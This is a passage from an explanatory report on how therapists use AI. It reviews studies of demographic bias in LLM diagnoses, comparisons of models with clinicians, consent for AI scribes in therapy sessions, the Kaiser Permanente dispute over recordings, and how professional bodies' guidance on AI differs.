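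McCalla, Li and colleagues found much larger differences in diagnosis in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026). They gave ten models 1,152 short case descriptions and asked for a single diagnosis each time. When the description clearly fitted anorexia, the models nearly always diagnosed it, whoever the client was. When the description was ambiguous, the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White clients, 62% of Black clients and 71% of Latino and Latina clients. They diagnosed anorexia in 20.1% of low-income clients and 27.2% of high-income clients.

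The abstract describes Black clients as over six times more likely to get a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The diagnosis rates were 62% and 24.8%, so Black clients got the diagnosis 2.5 times as often, which is still a large gap. It is less clear which group got the worse diagnosis. McCalla and colleagues intended the ambiguous cases to point mainly to anorexia, but in the example they print, the client has low appetite, social withdrawal and flat emotion after a stressful event, and denies any preoccupation with food or weight. Many clinicians would consider depression first.

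In 720 answers about White women, none of the ten models diagnosed depression, although the models often disagreed with one another elsewhere. This result is strange enough to need checking. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical for every group, and they have published the cases, so other researchers can test whether anything besides the client's identity differed.

Young and Matthews found almost the opposite in general medicine. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patients' race and sex. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models rated pain practically the same for every group. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered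 far more. Depending on that choice, the same White male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

The two studies used different models, prompts and medical problems, so any explanation for the contrast is tentative. But McCalla and colleagues' clear cases suggest that identity has more influence when symptoms are ambiguous, as they often are in therapy.

| Study | Field | Cases | Models | Differences between groups |
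|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Social care | 617 real records | Llama 3, Gemma and two from 2019 | Gemma played down women's needs; Llama 3 didn't |
| Bouguettaya and colleagues | Psychiatry | 10 | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, NewMes-15 | Treatment changed, diagnosis hardly did |
| Pendse and colleagues | Psychiatry | 97 training cases | Six, mainly GPT-4o | No significant racial gap in accuracy; some diagnoses and wording differed |
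| McCalla and colleagues | Eating disorders | 1,152 invented cases | Ten, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Large differences in ambiguous cases |
| Young and Matthews | Pain | 56 | 17, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | None after correction in the larger study |

The newest commercial models named in these tests date from 2025, so therapists who use chatbots today are probably using models that none of the tests covered.

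Bias in general medicine can also affect who sees a therapist. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (2025), ten models answered questions about patients with digestive problems. The odds that they recommended a mental health assessment were 49% higher for low-income patients than for the comparison group, and 63% higher for Black patients without housing. Some of these patients might welcome the referral, but others might find that a doctor has blamed their stomach pain on stress.

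### Interpreters, mixed languages and idioms

There is much less evidence on clients who speak through an interpreter or switch languages. Even general medicine has little experience with these patients, since Wolfe and Welsh report that emergency staff used AI scribes mainly in less urgent visits without an interpreter. McCalla and colleagues described some clients as having "limited English", and this label raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by 22%. But the rest of each description was in fluent English, so the study didn't test the effect of how such a client would speak.

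An interpreted session is hard for an AI scribe to process because it has three voices and two languages, and interpreters often speak as the client ("I can't sleep"). The scribe might attribute the client's words to a third person, or transcribe both languages and count one complaint twice. If the interpreter softens a statement about suicide, the softened version goes into the note as the client's own words. A scribe set to English may also drop a phrase that a bilingual client says in Spanish, or replace it with English words that sound similar.

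Idioms can cause errors even when every word is correct. Suppose a Punjabi-speaking client says that her heart is sinking, meaning that she is overwhelmed by worry and shame. If the interpreter translates the phrase literally, the model may list a heart symptom. If he translates it as "I'm depressed", the model never receives the original phrase. In both cases the therapist loses a reason to ask what the client meant.

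*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) examines whether models reproduce cultural differences in how people express depression, and notes that research on cultural bias in this field is scarce. A model could overapply such a pattern and interpret an Asian client's back pain as depression when she has hurt her back. It is safer if the note keeps an unfamiliar phrase in the client's own words and the therapist adds the meaning after asking the client.

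### Comparing models with clinicians

Clinicians have biases too. Research cited by McCalla and colleagues shows that clinicians disproportionately diagnose schizophrenia in African Americans who have symptoms of a mood disorder. They are also more likely to diagnose depression in women than in men with identical symptoms, and tend to miss anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer people.

Few studies test clinicians and models on the same cases. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) tested both for a bias that affects people with a history of trauma. Clinicians who learn of a trauma sometimes diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) even when the client's symptoms point to a different disorder. The researchers gave 232 mental health professionals and four models descriptions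 of a client with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one with a substance use disorder. In some versions, the client experienced a car accident or sexual assault after the symptoms began.

| Correct choice when the case included sexual assault | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OCD diagnosis | 46% | 91% |
| OCD treatment | 43% | 91% |
| Substance use diagnosis | 84% | 99% |
| Substance use treatment | 38% | 99% |

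Llama 3 was the only model that made errors, but the models still showed the bias. Including a sexual assault in a case raised their average ratings of how likely PTSD was from between 1 and 1.5 to above 5, on a scale of 1 to 7. The comparison covers only two short cases, with answers chosen from a list, and the models date from January 2025 or earlier.

*Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared how well language models and professionals diagnosed personality disorders from first-person accounts. The models identified 97.9% of people with borderline personality disorder, while the professionals identified 66.7%. But only 72.7% of the models' borderline diagnoses were correct, compared with all of the professionals'. A therapist who relied on the models would therefore miss fewer people with the disorder but diagnose it in some who don't have it. The models also missed most cases of narcissistic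 personality disorder.

None of these studies tested a therapist and a model working together. Two opinions help most when their errors differ. If a therapist and a model both tend to overlook anorexia in poorer clients, the model's answer will make her more confident in the same mistake. If she leans toward diagnosing schizophrenia in a Black client and the model suggests depression, the disagreement could prompt her to ask more about his mood. But Wislocki and colleagues cite evidence that people can absorb a model's bias and carry it into later decisions made without the model.

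A therapist can check for some of these errors herself. She can describe a case without the client's race, income or other details that don't seem relevant, ask for a plan, and then ask again in a new chat with those details included. She should repeat each version a few times, because plans vary even when the description is the same. If the model leaves out medication or suggests guardianship only when the client is described as Black, she has good reason to distrust the advice.

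## Telling clients and asking for consent

A therapist can't decide for a client who else may hear the session. A client who talks about an affair usually assumes that only her therapist is listening. If an AI scribe is running, it also sends her words to a company's servers, and she might have said less had she known.

Trust also affects whether therapy works. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) counts the quality of the client-therapist relationship among the strongest predictors of outcome. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) argues that confidentiality lets patients risk saying things they have never said elsewhere. When a trainee sits in on a session, the therapist can introduce her and the client can object or get used to her, but the client may not notice recording software unless someone mentions it.

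Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, says in Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026) that clients may subtly change what they disclose if they know something else is listening. Telling clients about the AI may therefore make some of them more guarded, but a therapist who says nothing in order to keep them candid is misleading them.

### What clients need to know and what they hear

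Before agreeing to an AI scribe, a client needs to know that it records the session, what it keeps (audio, transcript or draft note), where and for how long, who can access these records, and whether anyone trains AI models on them. She also needs to know that she can refuse without losing anything, including her therapist's goodwill.

Contracts between health systems and AI companies differ on many of these points, Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told The Markup (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026). A therapist therefore has to find out the terms for her own tool. The table compares what reporters heard from Kaiser Permanente, which uses a scribe called Abridge, and from Berries, which sells a scribe to therapists.

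| Question | Kaiser Permanente | Berries |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the audio exist? | Up to 14 days | Deleted immediately after processing |
| What happens to the transcript? | Deleted after "a limited period" | Stored on servers in the United States |
| Does the session train AI models? | No | No |

Neither organization put a number of days on the transcript, which is easier to search and copy than audio.

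Clients are often told less than this. UCSF Health, a California health system, tells patients that its scribe records the visit, needs their permission and drafts a note that the clinician edits. It also says that "AI note-taking is safe and your privacy is always protected." No health system can promise that. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told Michigan Public that plenty of systems that fully comply with HIPAA still have major data breaches.

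CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026), from a telehealth resource center in California, advises clinicians to explain the tool aloud in plain language, let patients opt out without penalty, and stop recording if a patient changes their mind. It suggests writing "AI scribe explained; patient verbally consented/declined" in the record. That entry shows that the clinician mentioned the scribe, but not how fully they explained it.

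How much a consent script explains can change whether people agree. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports how 103 patients in New York responded to two versions of a script. After a brief description of the AI scribe, 81.6% agreed to its use. After a longer description that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 55.3% agreed. A longer script can also alarm people by what it emphasizes, and these were medical patients, not therapy clients. Still, a clinic that uses only the short version is probably recording some people who would refuse if they had the facts.

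### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser announced in 2024 that it was introducing Abridge, which is now available in 40 of its hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. In June 2026, The Markup published complaints from Kaiser mental health staff who said they couldn't find out what happened to the recordings. Several clinicians said the consent process didn't cover where Kaiser stored recordings, how long it kept them or who had access to them.

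Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, is on her union's bargaining committee. She says that when the committee asked about privacy safeguards, managers replied that Kaiser was compliant and had experts to vet the technology, but declined to show proof. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, says Kaiser also refused her requests for an explanation. She says that when a colleague raised concerns, a supervisor called it unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

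Marcucci-Morris also represents colleagues whom Kaiser investigates over late notes or trouble managing their caseloads. She says managers in the investigation meetings often recommend Abridge as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. She considers this coercive because a therapist who fears for her job is hardly free to refuse.

Patients may also feel pressure. According to Marcucci-Morris, Kaiser trains clinicians to explain that the scribe reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, so patients who refuse may feel they are making their doctor's life harder. Pacheco had a similar experience as a patient. Her doctor told her about the plan to use the scribe but didn't ask permission. When Pacheco refused, the doctor stopped recording but seemed uncomfortable, and she later changed doctors.

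Kaiser denies recording people without permission. Its spokesperson said that clinicians must get consent first and that Kaiser's data processing meets HIPAA requirements. The spokesperson also said that Kaiser keeps recordings for no longer than 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI models. In Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, spokesperson Vincent Staupe said that using the AI scribe was optional for clinicians and patients. Abridge's privacy policy allows it to develop products from conversations after removing identifying details, but Staupe said that Abridge doesn't train its models on Kaiser's patient data. He did not tell Proof News how long Kaiser kept recordings.

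Most of the critics are union members, and AI was an issue in their contract talks. Mental health workers in Northern California held a one-day strike over it in March 2026. The critics therefore have a reason to present Kaiser's conduct as badly as possible, and nobody has published records of the disciplinary meetings. But the two accounts could both be true, because a tool can be optional under company policy while a manager urges it on a therapist who is behind on her notes. Kaiser told a reporter about the 14-day limit and could also tell its therapists, who need to know it when clients ask.

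Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, told Proof News that the AI scribe's draft notes were "pretty darn good", but she wants Kaiser to destroy the audio as soon as she finishes a note. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* reports that 7,260 physicians in one Kaiser medical group used AI scribes between October 2023 and December 2024, and that mental health was among the specialties where use was more likely. The mental health users were presumably psychiatrists, whose appointments often concern medication, so their acceptance doesn't show that therapists are wrong to worry about using the scribe in hour-long sessions.

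### Clients who found out by accident

Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* recounts cases that Laurie Clarke reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025. In one, Declan, a 31-year-old man in Los Angeles, suggested turning off the cameras during a video session because the connection was poor. His therapist then shared his screen by mistake, and Declan watched him type what Declan was saying into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. Declan began repeating the chatbot's ideas, such as that his thinking was too black and white, and the therapist agreed enthusiastically. When Declan confronted him at the next session, the therapist cried and said he had run out of ideas, but still charged for the session.

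Hope, who was 25, messaged her therapist after her dog died and received a tender reply. The therapist had forgotten to delete her instruction to the AI at the top, which asked for a "more human, heartfelt" version. She explained that she had never had a dog. Hope had gone into therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people. Clarke also grew suspicious of an unusually long and polished email from her own therapist, who said that she dictated longer emails to AI. Clarke still wondered whether the therapist had pasted her private message into ChatGPT.

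When Molly Quinn's therapist mentioned an AI note-taker, Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, asked for time to research it because she wanted to know where her words would go. Halfway through that session, she noticed that her therapist wasn't taking notes and had propped up an iPad. Quinn kept talking, but she felt sick afterward and canceled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn told Michigan Public that "the trust was gone", and she found someone else.

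Clarke looked for other clients on Reddit, where people with a grievance are more likely to reply, so these cases can't show how common secret use is. Counting complaints wouldn't show this either, because most clients whose therapists hide their AI use well will never find out. The cases do show that the harm doesn't depend on a data breach. Hope's therapist may have typed nothing that could identify her, but Hope had believed the sympathy in the message was her therapist's own.

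### What therapy clients report

There are few studies of real therapy clients, and their findings are less uniform than these stories. In *I Don't Trust AI*, Bates, Antor and colleagues (2026) asked 14 college-aged people with recent counseling experience to write about AI in counseling. The participants mostly accepted it for scheduling and billing, but several worried about its use for notes and records. They expected counselors to tell them about any use, and one said they would stop seeing a counselor who used AI "in or related to my sessions". All 14 came from one university, and the researchers did not test whether they would act on their opinions.

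Clients who know about a tool and stay in treatment may be content with it. In the Eleos trial, described earlier, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues found that clients rated their satisfaction at 4.50 on average when their therapists used the platform and 4.43 when they didn't. Nobody withdrew, but the trial was small enough to miss a moderate difference in satisfaction, and anyone who disliked the idea of recording could have declined to join.

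A Swedish trial separated the effect of AI feedback from the effect of being told that AI wrote it (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*). In the trial, 263 adults joined a study of a nine-week online program, and 176 of them received weekly written feedback from either a therapist or an OpenAI model whose drafts a psychologist reviewed. The researchers truthfully told about half of the 176 who wrote the feedback and misled the rest. All had agreed beforehand that the researchers might deceive them.

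Before treatment, 74% of the people screened rated the program as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. But during treatment, those told their feedback came from AI rated the relationship about as highly as those told it came from a human. Their anxiety scores at the end were 0.73 points lower than the other group's on a 68-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 4.1 higher. When the researchers offered to reveal the true source, only about 20% wanted to know.

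This is encouraging for therapists who fear that honesty will ruin the treatment, but the trial stopped early with just over half the planned participants, and many of them were unsure whether to believe what the researchers had told them. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those told "human" averaged 46.5 and those told "AI" averaged 26.5. The program also used written homework and did not involve recording an hour of conversation.

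Some clients now suspect AI even when none is used. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, used a language model to search 75,777 chats from a WhatsApp crisis helpline in India where counselors worked without AI. The share of chats in which the client suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Suspicion often followed unanswered questions and repetitive or impersonal replies.

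When clients suspected AI was involved, 82% became less suspicious or moved on after the counselor reassured them, compared with 48% when the counselor returned to the client's problem without answering. The counselors chose how to respond, so the clients in the two groups may have differed. More importantly, these counselors could truthfully write "this is not AI". A counselor who sends AI-drafted replies would be lying if they wrote that, so they need an honest answer ready.

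### What patients, survey panels and actors report

Medical patients are more comfortable with scribes, though less so when discussing mental health. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 74.8% were comfortable with a physician using one. But many said they would be more likely to censor themselves on subjects that often come up in therapy: 35.0% on mental health, 40.8% on sexual health and 51.5% on illegal activity. And 59.2% did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data, although many scribes can't work without sending data to the vendor.

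In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (2026), 26 of 54 patients said they would be likely to opt in to an AI scribe, and 13 said they would be unlikely to. When asked how often clinicians should seek consent, 24 wanted clinicians to ask every time they used the scribe, and only six wanted to agree once for all future visits, such as by signing an intake form.

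Online panels react more negatively, even to AI that isn't used in treatment. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed advertisements for fictitious family doctors to 1,276 US adults. When the advertisement mentioned AI for administrative work, average ratings of trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to 3.66 out of 5, and ratings of empathy fell from 4.00 to 3.80. The effects are small, and the participants were judging a stranger from an advertisement.

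The survey of 201 adults that Psychiatric News reported also covered therapy by text. Open use of AI lowered acceptability by 2.89 points on the seven-point scale, and secret use lowered it by 4.80. The drop with open use was about two-fifths smaller in text therapy and about a third smaller in video sessions. The survey didn't cover the use of AI for note-taking.

The most positive accounts come from actors playing patients. One of the four in the study by Bokhari and colleagues said that talking to a psychiatrist who used a scribe came to feel like talking to a friend. Actors can judge whether a psychiatrist looks at them, but these actors had no private information of their own to protect.

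People may judge AI more harshly in advance than once they are in treatment, which would explain why the results of the panels and the Swedish trial differ. Another possible explanation is that people who dislike AI stay out of such trials. None of these studies compared what clients disclose in recorded and unrecorded therapy, which is what a therapist most needs to know.

### Clients who can't easily refuse

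A client in crisis may agree to anything that seems to bring help sooner. A recording could preserve the client's exact words about suicide, but in the 2020 test on therapy recordings, speech recognition made more errors on sentences about harm. Therapists will usually do better to leave the scribe off and write that note themselves.

Psychosis and mania can make it harder for a client to give informed consent. Bokhari and colleagues note that impaired attention, mood, understanding or reasoning can affect a patient's ability to make decisions. But many people with psychosis can make their own decisions, so a diagnosis alone doesn't show that a client can't consent. The therapist can ask the client to explain in his own words what will happen to the recording. If he can't, or if he fears that people are monitoring him, she should not record. A client who agreed while manic should get another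 chance to decide once he is well, ideally before the company is due to delete the recording.

Local law determines who must consent when the client is a minor, but a parent may sign even though the teenager is unwilling. A 15-year-old who wants to talk about his sexuality may worry more about his mother reading the transcript than about the software company. The therapist should tell him truthfully whether she could get it, and should accept his refusal even if she has agreed.

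In couples and group therapy, CTRC's guide advises getting consent from everyone present. This makes unanimous agreement much less likely:

Chance that everyone agrees = (chance that one person agrees)ⁿ

Here n is the number of people, and the formula assumes that they decide independently. With the agreement rates from Lawrence and colleagues' two scripts, both members of a couple would agree 67% of the time after the brief explanation and 31% after the full one. All members of a group of eight would agree 20% of the time after the brief explanation and under 1% after the full one. Real groups will agree more often, partly because people are reluctant to be the one who objects. A therapist should ask each member privately beforehand and, if anyone refuses, leave the scribe off without saying who refused. Couples have a further reason for caution, since either partner might later want the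 transcript for a custody dispute.

Clients sent to therapy by a court have the least freedom to refuse a scribe that records their sessions. A man on probation may expect his therapist to report a refusal as a lack of cooperation. He may also have the most to lose from a recording. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 77.7% of patients wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. The safest default is not to record these clients. A therapist who does offer a scribe should promise to leave the client's answer out of any report to the court, if she is free to make that promise.

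### When the AI receives no client data

Therapists disagree about whether they must disclose AI use that involves no client information. Those who see no need argue that asking a chatbot a general question is like looking something up in a textbook, which therapists don't announce. Clients who hear about every template and search may also stop paying attention before the therapist gets to the recording. One heart patient in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025) took a similar view, seeing no reason to treat AI differently from any other computer system a doctor uses. The results from Reis and colleagues suggest that mentioning even administrative AI reduces trust somewhat, with no obvious benefit to the client.

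Supporters of disclosure can cite the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, which holds that patients are entitled to meaningful disclosure of how these tools are used in their care and a genuine chance to decline. It doesn't limit this to uses that involve client data. It also warns that the details that make a case worth analyzing often identify the client, so a therapist may enter client data without realizing it.

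Bates and colleagues' participants were also divided. One was happy with anything that eased a counselor's workload, as long as patient information went into an AI only for scheduling reminders. The participant who would leave over AI "related to" her sessions objected to a much wider range of uses.

A therapist deciding whether to tell a client about AI use should consider whether he would reasonably take the result as her own thinking or feeling. Hope's case shows that considering privacy alone isn't enough. The therapist can use AI to make a blank form or look up a drug interaction without mentioning it, but she should tell the client if it drafts personal messages or shapes the formulation of his case, even if she never enters his name. At the start of treatment, she can cover routine background use in a sentence and invite him to ask more.

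### An example of a consent conversation

Suppose the therapist treating Nadia, the invented nurse from the treatment planning section, wants to try an AI scribe. The therapist first reads the contract and learns that the company deletes the audio after she signs the note, or after 14 days at the latest, and the transcript after 30 days. She raises the subject with Nadia at the start of a session, before turning the scribe on.

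"I'd like to ask you about a program that would record our sessions and draft my notes," she says. "The recording goes to a company outside this clinic, which deletes the audio within two weeks and the transcript within a month. Until then I have access to them, and so do a few of the company's support staff if something breaks. The company isn't allowed to train its AI on them. I correct the note, and it stays in your file. No company can guarantee that it will never have a breach. You can say no, or change your mind halfway through a session, and I'll write notes the way I always have. It won't affect your treatment, and I won't mind."

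The therapist then asks Nadia what she has understood and what worries her. Nadia asks whether the hospital where she works could get the recording, because she has talked about giving a patient the wrong dose. Her therapist says she wouldn't give it to the hospital, but a court might be able to order her or the company to hand over whatever still exists. Nadia wants to think about it. The therapist leaves the program off, moves the tablet out of sight and takes notes by hand.

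The next week, Nadia agrees to try it, except when they discuss the dosing error. Her therapist shows her how to pause the recording and tells her she can do so without giving a reason. The therapist writes in the file the date, what she explained about storage, access, training and refusal, and that Nadia agreed on the condition that they pause the recording for one subject. She does not name the subject.

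## What professional bodies advise

Professional bodies differ on whether they would require a consent conversation like Nadia's, what should happen to transcripts, and how far a model may influence a diagnosis. They agree that clinicians remain responsible for whatever they do with AI's help. Most also tell clinicians to check AI output, but give little guidance on how to do so.

### Which guidance is binding

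The clearest binding rules come from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), the largest professional organization for therapists in the UK. Its *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) took effect on November 1. Members who don't follow the framework risk their registration, and complaints panels use it as a reference. Before using any AI tool, members must assess its risks. They must also be able to show that they can use it competently, understand where the data goes, are open about using it, have clients' consent and still make their own decisions.

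US guidance is mostly advisory. The American Psychological Association published ethical guidance on AI in June 2025 for psychologists who provide health care. Ethical Psychology's blog summary, *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), lists the guidance's main duties as patient safety, privacy, equity and competence. In September 2026 the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the association, wrote that the association still had no formal guidelines on AI, only the 2025 guidance and a brief advisory. The division's own recommendations aren't association policy either.

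Even formal guidelines would not be enforceable, because the American Psychological Association (APA) enforces only the standards in its Ethics Code. State licensing boards can also adopt that code and discipline psychologists who aren't APA members. A draft revision, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), explains this and names AI among the areas it covers. The APA was still discussing the draft at its August 2026 convention, according to the program, *Ethics Committee Presents*. Until the APA adopts a new code, the old one applies, which predates today's language models.

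In June 2025, the US National Association of Social Workers (NASW, 2025) adopted practice standards that require clinical social workers to be transparent and knowledgeable about AI ("shall") and advise them to use judgment in bringing it into their practice ("should"). A year later, NASW announced in *National Survey Finds Most Social Workers Already Using Artificial Intelligence* that the group revising its Code of Ethics was recommending extra guidance on AI. Two-thirds of the 1,179 social workers surveyed named clear ethical guidelines as the profession's most pressing need.

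The American Counseling Association's *Recommendations for Practicing Counselors and Their Use of AI* are advisory, though several cite the association's code of ethics. The American Psychiatric Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* page summarizes a position statement that addresses developers and researchers as well as psychiatrists. The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* describes the society's guidelines largely as requirements. Only members can read the full text, so a client can't easily look up what her psychologist is supposed to do.

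### When to ask the client

The bodies differ on when consent is needed. For BACP, it depends on whether personal data goes into the tool. The Australian Psychological Society requires written consent if a tool involves client data, influences clinical decisions or contributes to the client's record. The American Psychiatric Association says patients should know if AI is driving clinical decisions. NASW's *Ethical Standard of the Month* applies the social workers' code to any technology, and says clients should hear the technology's pros and cons and have choices about its use.

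The table shows how these rules apply to two situations from Nadia's treatment. In one, an AI scribe records her session. In the other, her therapist gives a chatbot an anonymous summary and asks it for a case formulation.

| Body | AI scribe | Anonymous question to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| BACP | Informed consent | Openness about using AI, but no consent if the summary is truly anonymous |
| Australian Psychological Society | Written consent for that tool | Written consent if the answer influences clinical decisions |
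| American Counseling Association | Explicit consent | Explicit consent |
| NASW | Information and choices | Probably the same |
| American Psychiatric Association | Not covered in its summary | Information if AI drives the decision |

The psychiatrists' wording leaves the most room for not disclosing AI use. A psychiatrist who agrees with a model's suggestion will probably feel that she made the decision herself, so she may not think of it as "driven" by AI.

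The Australian rule is harder to avoid. It still applies if a psychologist removes the client's name, and blanket consent to "AI use" doesn't count, because a scribe and a digital mood diary carry different risks. The drawback is that clients get more forms, which they may sign without reading. Gemma Sharp, the psychologist who led the work on the guidelines, says clients are "almost too willing to give consent". She advises going through the details slowly and raising the subject again later, since a client may feel differently a week after agreeing.

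Many American psychologists don't follow a firm rule on consent. In a survey by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, 40.9% of AI users said they obtain informed consent before using AI with patient data, 26.8% said they don't, and 32.3% said it depends. Only 13.3% reported entering protected health information at all, so the 26.8% can't all have put client data into AI without asking. Many of those who hadn't entered any were probably describing what they would do, or meant that the question didn't apply to them.

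### Client data in general chatbots

These bodies' conditions rule out pasting an identifiable client's story into a free general chatbot, though none of them bans general chatbots outright. In Coyle's *AI and Clinical Social Work*, an article in NASW's magazine, the social worker Marina Badillo-Diaz says free tools don't come with HIPAA compliance, so therapists can't enter identifiable information. NASW's *AI and Social Work* page tells members to vet vendors and keep identifying details to a minimum. Sharp says a psychologist who pays for an AI service should not have her data used for training.

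The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy adds that a tool handling protected health information needs a signed business associate agreement, the contract in which a vendor accepts duties under HIPAA. It calls removing identifying details the minimum standard. Of the 39 psychologists in the National Register's survey who had entered protected health information, 27 said their tool was HIPAA compliant, but only 21 said they had an agreement. At least six therefore said their tool was compliant without reporting an agreement. They may have relied on the vendor's marketing. Coyle advises social workers to check such claims themselves.

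### Whether to keep the transcript

The guidance conflicts most with how scribes handle transcripts. The Australian Psychological Society counts AI-generated transcripts as part of the clinical record, which psychologists must store securely under privacy law and the society's record-keeping rules. A vendor that deletes transcripts after 30 days, like the one in Nadia's example, could cause a problem for an Australian psychologist, even though quick deletion protects the client if someone breaks into the vendor's servers.

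BACP requires records to include all notes, communications and other information that a member holds about a client. A transcript would be part of the record while the therapist has it, but BACP's framework contains no instruction to keep one. NASW's documentation standard covers progress notes and separately stored psychotherapy notes but doesn't mention recordings or transcripts. The American Counseling Association suggests that supervisors might use AI to read transcripts of their trainees' sessions. Someone would have to keep the transcripts at least until the AI had read them, but the recommendations give no time limit.

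The Australian guidelines also require psychologists to label AI-produced content. A label could help a colleague who later finds an odd sentence in the file and wonders whether the therapist wrote it. The guidelines also cover clients who want to record sessions with their own AI tools. Psychologists should discuss the request and, if they decline, explain why, for example that the client's app may be less secure than the psychologist's.

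### Diagnosis, planning and what psychologists accept

All five bodies allow AI to support clinical thinking, but they set different limits. The American Counseling Association tells counselors not to use AI as the *sole* tool for diagnosis, so it may inform one. Its *Recommendations for Client Use and Caution of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the public, warns against using AI for formal diagnoses at all. The difference makes sense only if counselors exercise their own judgment, because a client whose counselor accepts whatever the model suggests has little more protection than a client using the model alone.

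Under the Australian guidelines, AI may not substitute for professional decisions, formulation or clinical judgment. Sharp is concerned about AI scribes that now suggest "next steps" for a client, since a psychologist who wanted only a note also gets treatment advice. The American Psychiatric Association likewise wants AI to augment treatment. It goes further than the others on developers, saying they should be liable for injuries if their systems don't follow evidence-based practice and standards of care.

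In a May 2026 video, BACP's *Ethics and the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of its ethics team advises therapists to outsource their admin but not their reflective practice. American psychologists' views don't follow that line. The National Register asked whether particular uses were ethical:

| Use of AI | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning treatment | 49.0% | 18.3% | 32.7% |
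| Writing goals | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.8% |
| Writing session notes | 38.1% | 17.7% | 44.2% |
| Writing reports | 30.2% | 17.5% | 52.3% |
| Interpreting data | 29.2% | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Privacy may again explain the order, since reports and test data, like notes, usually contain the client's details. A mistake in a report may also be harder to undo, because reports can affect a custody case or a child's schooling.

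The survey didn't attach conditions to these uses, whereas under most guidance the answer depends on consent, security and review. A psychologist who accepts AI notes only with the client's permission could reasonably have chosen any of the three answers. In the survey, 20.0% agreed that they trust AI, far fewer than considered it ethical for treatment planning. The two views are compatible only if psychologists check what AI produces.

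### Competence and bias

Each body expects clinicians to understand the tools they use. The Australian guidelines are the most practical. They advise psychologists to learn a tool's limits, examine the evidence for it and review it regularly as the vendor updates it. The American Counseling Association recommends learning about subjects such as algorithms, neural networks, computer vision and robotics, which may not teach a counselor that AI scribes tend to invent plans.

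Many clinicians have to find AI training themselves. In its tip sheet *Artificial Intelligence* (Galvan, 2026), NASW acknowledges that social workers have little uniform guidance and tells them to take responsibility for their own AI literacy. In the American Psychiatric Association's member survey, 80% of respondents were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. But training may not be enough. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites a 2026 randomized trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still susceptible to subtly wrong recommendations.

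One clinician can't do everything the guidance on bias calls for. NASW says social workers should ensure that their tools don't perpetuate systemic biases. A therapist with 25 clients can question an assumption in one draft, as the Australian guidelines recommend, but she can't tell from her own caseload whether a scribe omits more from Black clients' notes than from White clients'. Vendors and researchers would have to test for that. The American Counseling Association suggests that counselors could join teams that inspect AI systems and report back to the profession, which is a more realistic way to find such patterns. BACP's AI clause doesn't mention bias, though BACP members have a general duty to treat clients fairly.

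### What it takes to review every output

BACP makes members responsible for critically evaluating AI output. The Australian Psychological Society requires psychologists to review and edit it, and the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy wants them to review AI-assisted documentation before it enters a record. In the National Register's survey, 96.6% of clinicians who use AI said they review or edit AI content before official use. But that could mean a quick skim or a careful check of each sentence, and therapists in *TN-Eval* missed errors when they judged notes by general impression.

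Suppose a therapist sees six clients a day and gets a 25-sentence draft note for each. If she has searchable transcripts and needs 15 seconds to find the support for a sentence, checking each note will take about six minutes, or 38 minutes a day. This should catch most fabrications. To look for omissions, she would also have to read the transcripts, which would take two and a half hours a day at 6,000 words each and 240 words a minute. Writing six notes by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take an hour and a half.

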